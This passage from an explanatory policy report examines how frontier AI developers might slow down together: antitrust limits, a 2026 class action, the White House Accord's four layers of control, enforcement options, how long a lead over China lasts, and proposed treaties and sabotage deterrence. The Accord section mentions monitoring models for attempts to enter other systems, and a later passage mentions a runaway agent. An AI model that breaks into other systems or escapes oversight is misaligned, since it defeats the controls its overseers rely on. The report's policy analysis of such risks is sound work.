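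Fingerprints would also help verify delays. A company could publish a fingerprint of its training schedule each quarter and keep the schedule secret. If it later announced a six-week delay, an embedded evaluator could read the old schedule, check it against the fingerprint and confirm the original date. The schedule might still have been unrealistic, so the evaluator would need to see whether the company had reserved the chips and prepared the data to start on time.

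## Is an agreement between competitors lawful, and who would enforce it?

An agreement between developers to slow down might be illegal, even if evaluators could confirm that every developer was keeping it. Competition law exists to keep rivals competing, and such an agreement would have them hold back together.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate it, so Anthropic's delayed training run and OpenAI's September pause comply with section 1 if each company decided alone.

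Almost every contract restrains trade, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They use two tests, as Holland & Knight explains. Some agreements are automatically illegal ("per se" illegal). These include price fixing, dividing up markets, and limits on output whose only purpose is to reduce competition. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it.

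A joint limit on the speed of AI development looks like a limit on output, because customers would get less capable models than they would under competition. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to make the agreement lawful if a court sees it as only a limit on output.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer that defends an agreement to pace AI development by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

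Developers could reply that their agreement shouldn't be automatically illegal, because the Supreme Court reserves that treatment for kinds of agreement it knows well, and judges have little experience with limits on dangerous AI. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court weighed the effects of a limit on televised college football instead of condemning it automatically, because a sports league can't exist without some cooperation, but the NCAA still lost. When courts weigh effects in this way, under the rule of reason, they look for benefits to competition, so preventing a catastrophe might count only to the extent that it made the products better or made the market work.

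The possible damages are also large. A successful private plaintiff recovers three times the actual loss, and a court can make any one of the defendants pay the whole amount. Suppose an illegal slowdown makes a $20-a-month service worth $1 a month less to 40 million subscribers for six months. They lose $240 million, so the defendants would owe $720 million. The loss would be hard to prove, since nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been.

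### Partial protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended, protects some joint work by competitors. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which would be $240 million in the example.

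The Act's definition of a joint venture limits this protection, which Holland & Knight calls partial. The definition covers joint research, testing and the exchange of research information, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict what participants research outside the venture, except to protect confidential information they contribute. If Anthropic and Google ran a joint laboratory to study alignment, the laboratory could qualify, but any promise they also made to postpone their own next models would probably fall outside the Act.

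A 2004 amendment extended the protection to organisations that set voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures. It covers these organisations but not the companies that take part in them.

### Four arrangements, from low risk to high

| Arrangement | Likely treatment in the United States | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing safety findings** | Rule of reason, usually low risk | Companies also exchange prices, launch dates or training plans |
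| **Common tests** | Rule of reason, low risk if the tests are open and accurate | The tests favour some companies' designs over others |
| **Common release standards** | Probably the rule of reason, moderate risk | Companies use the standard to exclude a rival or agree on release dates |
| **Joint limit on speed** | Possibly illegal per se | The agreement has no purpose beyond slowing everyone down |

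In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards is similar. Sharing information about progress with rivals is riskier, though firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need that information to keep pacing stable. An evaluator that reports only compliance would reduce this risk, but the promise itself could still be illegal.

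Companies can also misuse common tests to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A test that open-weight models could never pass, however safe they were in use, would invite a similar complaint.

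A release standard can also amount to an agreement to slow development. Holland & Knight gives the example of a capability checkpoint, where a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass alignment checks before its developer continues. Each company can still reach the checkpoint and complete the checks as fast as it likes. If the companies agreed instead that every new model must wait 90 days whatever its test results, they would be limiting speed directly. The firm advises that a court would view companies more favourably if they jointly fund safety research and each set their own timetable than if they agree to slow down.

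Antitrust law also discourages conditional promises such as "we will slow down if you do", which could be very useful in a stag hunt. The FTC treats an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepts it. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, an advertising company, after its chief executive used a public call with investors to propose ending a price war. A developer is therefore on safer legal ground if it slows down unconditionally, but that is also when it takes the most commercial risk.

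### European competition law

The central rule in Europe, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It specifically lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", a description that closely fits a joint limit on AI capability.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under EU competition law for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission didn't object to some of the companies' other cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the tank that held the cleaning fluid. The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would hold back one that might endanger it. That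 difference would help the developers defend an agreement, but the EU's prohibition on agreements that limit technical development covers both kinds of technology.

Article 101 also exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that safer AI is progress and that consumers benefit from it. The last two conditions would be harder to meet. Developers would have to explain why separate pauses or a law wouldn't be enough, and an agreement that covered every frontier developer would leave little competition in speed.

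In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), the legal scholars Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined 14 proposed forms of cooperation between AI developers, mainly under EU law. They found that some could conflict with that law and suggested ways to design cooperation to reduce the risk. Their work predates the current proposals, but it supports assessing each arrangement separately instead of asking whether "safety cooperation" in general is legal.

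### The class action of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in a federal court in California. According to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies reduced the value of their subscriptions by agreeing to slow down.

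The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite the July statement by the companies' employees, which acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the law doesn't allow competitors "to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers in 1978.

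The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object if the companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together. The July statement asked the government to act, so this protection weakens it as evidence.

The claim that the four companies agreed to anything is probably the weakest part of the case. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough. The executives endorsed a general idea, and the public replies set no speed, date or penalty. Google then released four frontier models in about a month, which makes an agreement to slow down less plausible. But if the plaintiffs could prove there was one, the companies could not defend themselves by showing that a member had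 broken it.

The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit. SpaceXAI later tried to leave the joint case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published 16 November 2026). That decision was procedural and did not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it would have been illegal.

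### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least allow them, with a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said in a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to collude.

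Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of cooperation. Existing law lets companies share most safety findings and develop common tests. A joint limit on speed, however, is so similar to conduct that courts condemn automatically that a careful lawyer would want an exemption first. Hawley's worry is reasonable, but Congress could limit an exemption to agency-approved agreements that don't cover prices or customers.

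The form of the waiver matters because the White House can't suspend the Sherman Act on its own. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an arrangement, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies either. The defendants in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) lost despite arguing that the government had known of and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices.

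Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is one possible route to a lawful agreement. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to serve national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under an approved agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials would have to find that limiting the pace of AI development serves national defence, and an administration that sees speed as the way to beat China is unlikely to do so.

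### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The administration has preferred voluntary safety controls. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a one-page document with four layers of control, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including their ability to help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks and their attempts to enter other systems.
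2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board reads both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It doesn't specify what makes an auditor independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone will publish the results. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The accord does allow that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

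A federal AI task force is following up on the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It commissioned the president's council of science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, told the companies to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law.

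On 3 December the task force and the companies set dates. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form its internal team and hire an external auditor
- announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are ready. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The dates make failure easier to see, since anyone can ask on 1 January which auditor a company has hired. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that misses a date breaks no law.

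The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, how much computing power they use, how capable their models become or whether new models help build their successors. That makes it less likely to violate antitrust law, but a president's signature wouldn't protect the companies if they used their regular meetings to agree to develop AI more slowly.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

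OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who in July had called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

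Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their AI safety group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the body already exists, but OpenAI's statement and The Information's report both indicate that the companies were still setting it up.

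According to Stan's summary of the reports, the authority would write standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. These standards could fill some gaps in the accord, which doesn't say who counts as an auditor. Nobody has explained what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

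Without federal oversight, an AI developer could ignore the new authority or leave it, which would make it very different from FINRA. Federal law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most changes to FINRA's rules.

The missing oversight also weakens the authority's position under antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to two outside dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. No agency had the power to review that decision, and the Supreme Court let the dealers sue under the Sherman Act. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust suit because the Securities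 and Exchange Commission supervised them. A private AI authority that punished a developer would be more like the exchange in *Silver*.

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, published a post accusing the leading American companies of forming a cartel. He objected less to safety rules than to who would write them. In November, Cohere signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories promised to follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing. Smaller developers may accept common rules more readily when governments and other companies help shape them. But like the accord, the declaration has no clear means of enforcement.

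### Who could punish a developer that cheats

A penalty deters cheating only if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating.

In the first two-developer example, a developer gained 1 unit by hurrying while its rival was careful. To deter this, the penalty must be more than 2 units if an enforcer catches half of all cheats, and more than 10 if it catches one in ten. An enforcer that catches fewer cheats therefore needs the power to impose larger penalties.

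| Enforcer | Whom it can bind | What it can do to a cheat | Antitrust risk of a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | Companies that sign | Sue for losses, if the promise was lawful | High |
| **Industry body** | Companies that join | Withdraw its approval or expel the member | High without government supervision |
| **Regulator** | Every developer its legal powers cover | Block a training run or release, fine the company or extend a waiting period | Low, because companies are obeying an order |
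| **Statute enforced in court** | Every developer the law covers | Impose the fines, damages or court orders that the law allows | Low, for the same reason |

A contract is the quickest option to arrange, but American courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement, so a developer could break an unlawful pacing contract without paying damages. Even if the contract were lawful, the other parties would struggle to calculate what they lost when a rival secretly trained for six weeks. An enormous penalty clause wouldn't solve this, because courts usually refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the likely loss. Contracts suit more modest promises, such as a promise to let an evaluator see certain records.

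An industry body can act faster than a government and knows the technology. But expelling a developer hurts it only if customers, insurers or governments insist on membership. If the members made cloud providers or chip makers refuse to serve an expelled developer, the penalty would be severe, but it could be an illegal boycott.

A regulator avoids most of the antitrust problem, since companies that each obey the same order don't need to agree with one another. It could also adjust a limit as models change, which is why Amodei's proposed law gives an agency power to extend the waiting period. The regulator would need staff who understand frontier models, and most of the powers it would need can come only from Congress.

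A statute can also set limits directly and leave enforcement to prosecutors and courts. This gives an agency less discretion, but a fixed number, such as a cap on computing power, can go out of date long before legislators update it. California's SB 53 (2025) instead requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This turns a company's own promise into a legal duty without any agreement between rivals. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If breaking a promise were worth $1 billion to a developer, a single $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if the state caught every violation.

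FINRA combines several of these enforcers. It is an industry body that does most of the daily work itself, under a law passed by Congress and the supervision of a government agency. An AI authority built the same way could punish developers that break the agreement, with much less antitrust risk. The stalled executive order could have added some federal oversight, but only an act of Congress could make every frontier developer join.

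## Can restraint hold while some developers stay outside?

An act of Congress could bind every developer in the United States, but not developers in China. How long restraint lasts would then depend on how far behind the developers outside the law's reach are and how fast they advance.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the outsiders are M months behind. Let f be the new speed of the group that slows down and s the speed of the outsiders, both as a share of the speed at which everyone moved before. The outsiders catch up after

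M / (s − f)

months, as long as they are faster than the group. If they keep their old speed, s is 1. They then catch a group that stops completely after M months and a group that halves its speed after 2M.

| How far behind the outsiders are | Group stops | Group halves its speed | Group slows by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open-weight models, early 2026) | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
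| 7 months (Chinese average since 2023) | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 14 months (top of the Chinese range) | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer than a complete stop, but it doesn't give safety researchers more extra time. If a group with a seven-month lead slows by a quarter, outsiders catch up after 28 months. By then the group has made 21 months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has delayed it by seven months, as a complete stop would. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the average lead over China.

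Slowing the outsiders too makes a large difference. If chip limits cut China to three-quarters speed while American companies run at half speed, China needs 28 months to catch up instead of 14, and the American companies gain 14 months of delay instead of seven.

Restraint can also continue after the leader loses its lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the United States could pause until China caught up, and then both would hold back together. This would work only if China feared the danger enough to stop once it caught up, and if no third country were close behind.

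### What imitation and chips change

Chinese developers might also slow down if American ones did, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data months after American companies do, at a much lower price.

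ChinaTalk bases its estimate of this benefit on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without any such help.

If that is right, and Chinese developers could otherwise keep up their pace, a complete American stop would last between 7 and 14 months. They could keep learning from existing American models for a while, but would then have to find the next improvements themselves.

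Giving up computing power may also shorten the lead less than expected, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about three months of their lead, not half of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that a tenfold advantage gave a lead of one to two years. On that estimate, halving computing power would shorten the lead by three and a half to seven months, though the lead would be longer to begin with.

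Delaying model releases would narrow the American lead even less. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for six more months, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to imitate, so the gap might hardly change. But ChinaTalk points out that delaying releases isn't pacing, since developers could still use the models internally.

These estimates are uncertain, and the gap differs between skills. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers are closest to American ones in programming by AI agents, partly because users can see an agent's actions even when a company hides the agent's reasoning. This skill is also among the most important for automating AI research. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China will fall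 further behind whether or not American companies slow down.

### One or two years, or many

In February 2025, Amodei proposed using export controls to keep the United States two years ahead so that companies could spend part of that time on safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. By November 2026, he thought American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

Amodei relies on rules at home and a lead over China. The Indian Express reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models better against theft, and stop unauthorised distillation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, lists three chip bills that Amodei supports. Amodei also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

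Lifland thinks Amodei believes a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small, though Amodei never quite says so. Lifland disagrees because he expects safety work to take longer than any plausible US lead would last, so he thinks the United States has to reach an agreement with China.

The calculation supports Lifland on this point only if he is right about how long the work takes. If a year of well-used delay would be enough, a seven-month lead and effective chip controls might provide it. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States could manage the risk from China even if it paused alone. Nobody can measure how many years of alignment research remain, so both sides are basing their policies on guesses.

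### Plan A and its fallback

In July 2026, Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, published its preferred plan, *AI 2040 Plan A*, as a detailed scenario. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

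*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial guide that quotes the scenario at length, describes these steps:

1. The United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models.
2. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". Frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, so that governments can object to a dangerous method and agree to ban it.
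3. The two countries make sure that they can destroy each other's computing power if the deal collapses.
4. AI systems help with alignment research as they become better aligned, and people hand over control only once they are certain of the result.

In the third step, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces could quickly seize the Chinese sites, so China would destroy its chips before that happened. The United States would do the same in Mongolia. The proposal calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

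The second step should weaken the race between companies because, as in Gan's model, nobody can get far ahead when every finding is public. But companies would keep their model weights secret. The paper warns that a secret project with a powerful enough open-weight model could reach superintelligence about two months after AI surpasses the top human experts.

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a complete stop, which it calls Plan S, because it doubts that a stop would last. It points out that the START nuclear treaties collapsed after thirty years, and thinks a ban on progress could end within about a decade and set off another race. If the deal is fragile, the group would rather use the time to study stronger systems. It accepts that Plan S is better if the deal is stable and stronger systems would add danger without helping safety research much.

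A serious problem with Plan A is that countries would keep building data centres while the deal lasted. If the deal then collapsed and the plan to destroy the data centres failed, countries would have far more computing power to race with than before. Larsen accepts that continuing to build is worthwhile only if secret projects are a serious worry and both the checks on data centres and the threat to destroy them are reliable.

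Plan A also needs the leading country to give up part of its advantage. It assumes that the American government acts in the best interests of the country and the world, and it expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. It expects China to accept because China is behind and would rather share control of the technology than let the United States get further ahead.

If the talks fail, the group falls back on Plan B, in which the United States goes no faster than it must to stay ahead and tries to slow China down to gain more time. Plan B is fairly close to what Amodei proposes now, though he wouldn't pause first.

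### A draft treaty for a complete stop

As an example of Plan S, Lifland cites *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China agreed to pause but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Their draft agreement therefore aims to cover the whole world.

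It limits how many calculations a developer may use to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ in further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

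These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in a week and the maximum in two years. States would have 120 days to move every group of chips larger than this into declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

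Limits on computation would weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore bans research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This is probably the most intrusive part of the plan, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ only about 5,000 such researchers.

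Any country could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused would have five days to explain. The Council could then order an inspection, demand that the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If any country was trying to build superintelligence, members could, as a last resort, sabotage its chips, seize them or destroy them by military force. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

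The vetoes weaken the treaty where it most needs to work. An inspection requires the whole Council's consent, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each country to also rely on its own intelligence services, and a refusal would arouse suspicion. The promise not to retaliate also wouldn't bind a country that had never joined.

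Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign such an agreement and that it would sacrifice the American lead. The draft could also go out of date. It mainly controls training, and they warn that states would also have to control the use of existing models if those models could do much of the work of AI research. By late 2026 AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, so a treaty that didn't restrict the use of current models might now be too weak.

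### Deterrence by sabotage

States may also hold one another back without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI if it could prevent it. They expect a threatened state to sabotage its rival's project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, then openly attacking data centres if necessary. If each side expects this, neither gains by racing to superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

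A state has reason to attack if

chance that the rival's project succeeds × loss if it does > cost of attacking.

Suppose a rival's success would do a state 200 units of harm, and attacking the rival would do the state 50, including the harm from retaliation. The state should attack once it thinks the rival has more than a 25 percent chance of success. Deterrence works only if the rival knows roughly where that threshold is and stays below it.

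A state may find it very hard to know when to attack an AI project, because it can't be sure how close the project is to superintelligence. Anthropic's public report, for example, understated how fast its own research was accelerating. Attacking too early could start a war over a project that would have failed, while waiting too long could allow the project to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states explain in advance what they would attack and how, and share more information about their projects. That would reduce mistakes, though a government that believes it is about to win has little reason to be open.

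Sabotage may also fail. A state can keep copies of its model weights in many places, and better algorithms make smaller, hidden projects more dangerous. Supporters usually reply that frontier training still needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and that repeated delays would be enough. The draft treaty would strengthen the threat of sabotage by gathering chips into known sites.

The most serious danger is escalation. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for attacks on a dangerous programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour limited cyberattacks before anything more violent, and would build data centres far from cities so that strikes kill fewer people. Even so, a country may have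 to attack first to make its threat credible, which nuclear deterrence doesn't require.

### What the governments had agreed by December 2026

President Trump opposes a slowdown. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he said in September that the United States must keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He and Chinese President Xi Jinping have nevertheless agreed to talk about the risks.

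After the United States and China met in Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would start an official dialogue on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes its spokesman). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would also set up a protocol, partly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

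At their September summit in Washington, the presidents agreed to hold the next exchange by November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

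The announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover, or what the countries would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

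An incident channel could stop a runaway agent from causing a war, but it wouldn't slow AI development. China has not publicly offered to slow down. Its Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of it. In 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party-owned newspaper, attacked Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage that Alberto quotes. The chip controls that Amodei's case for pacing depends on are therefore a large part of what China objects to.

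Even if the American and Chinese governments both wanted a limit, they would have to agree on whether the United States keeps its lead. The United States has a reason to prefer a rule that halves both countries' speed, because that would preserve its lead in capability. China has a reason to prefer a fixed ceiling, like the one in the draft treaty, because it could catch up before both countries had to stop.
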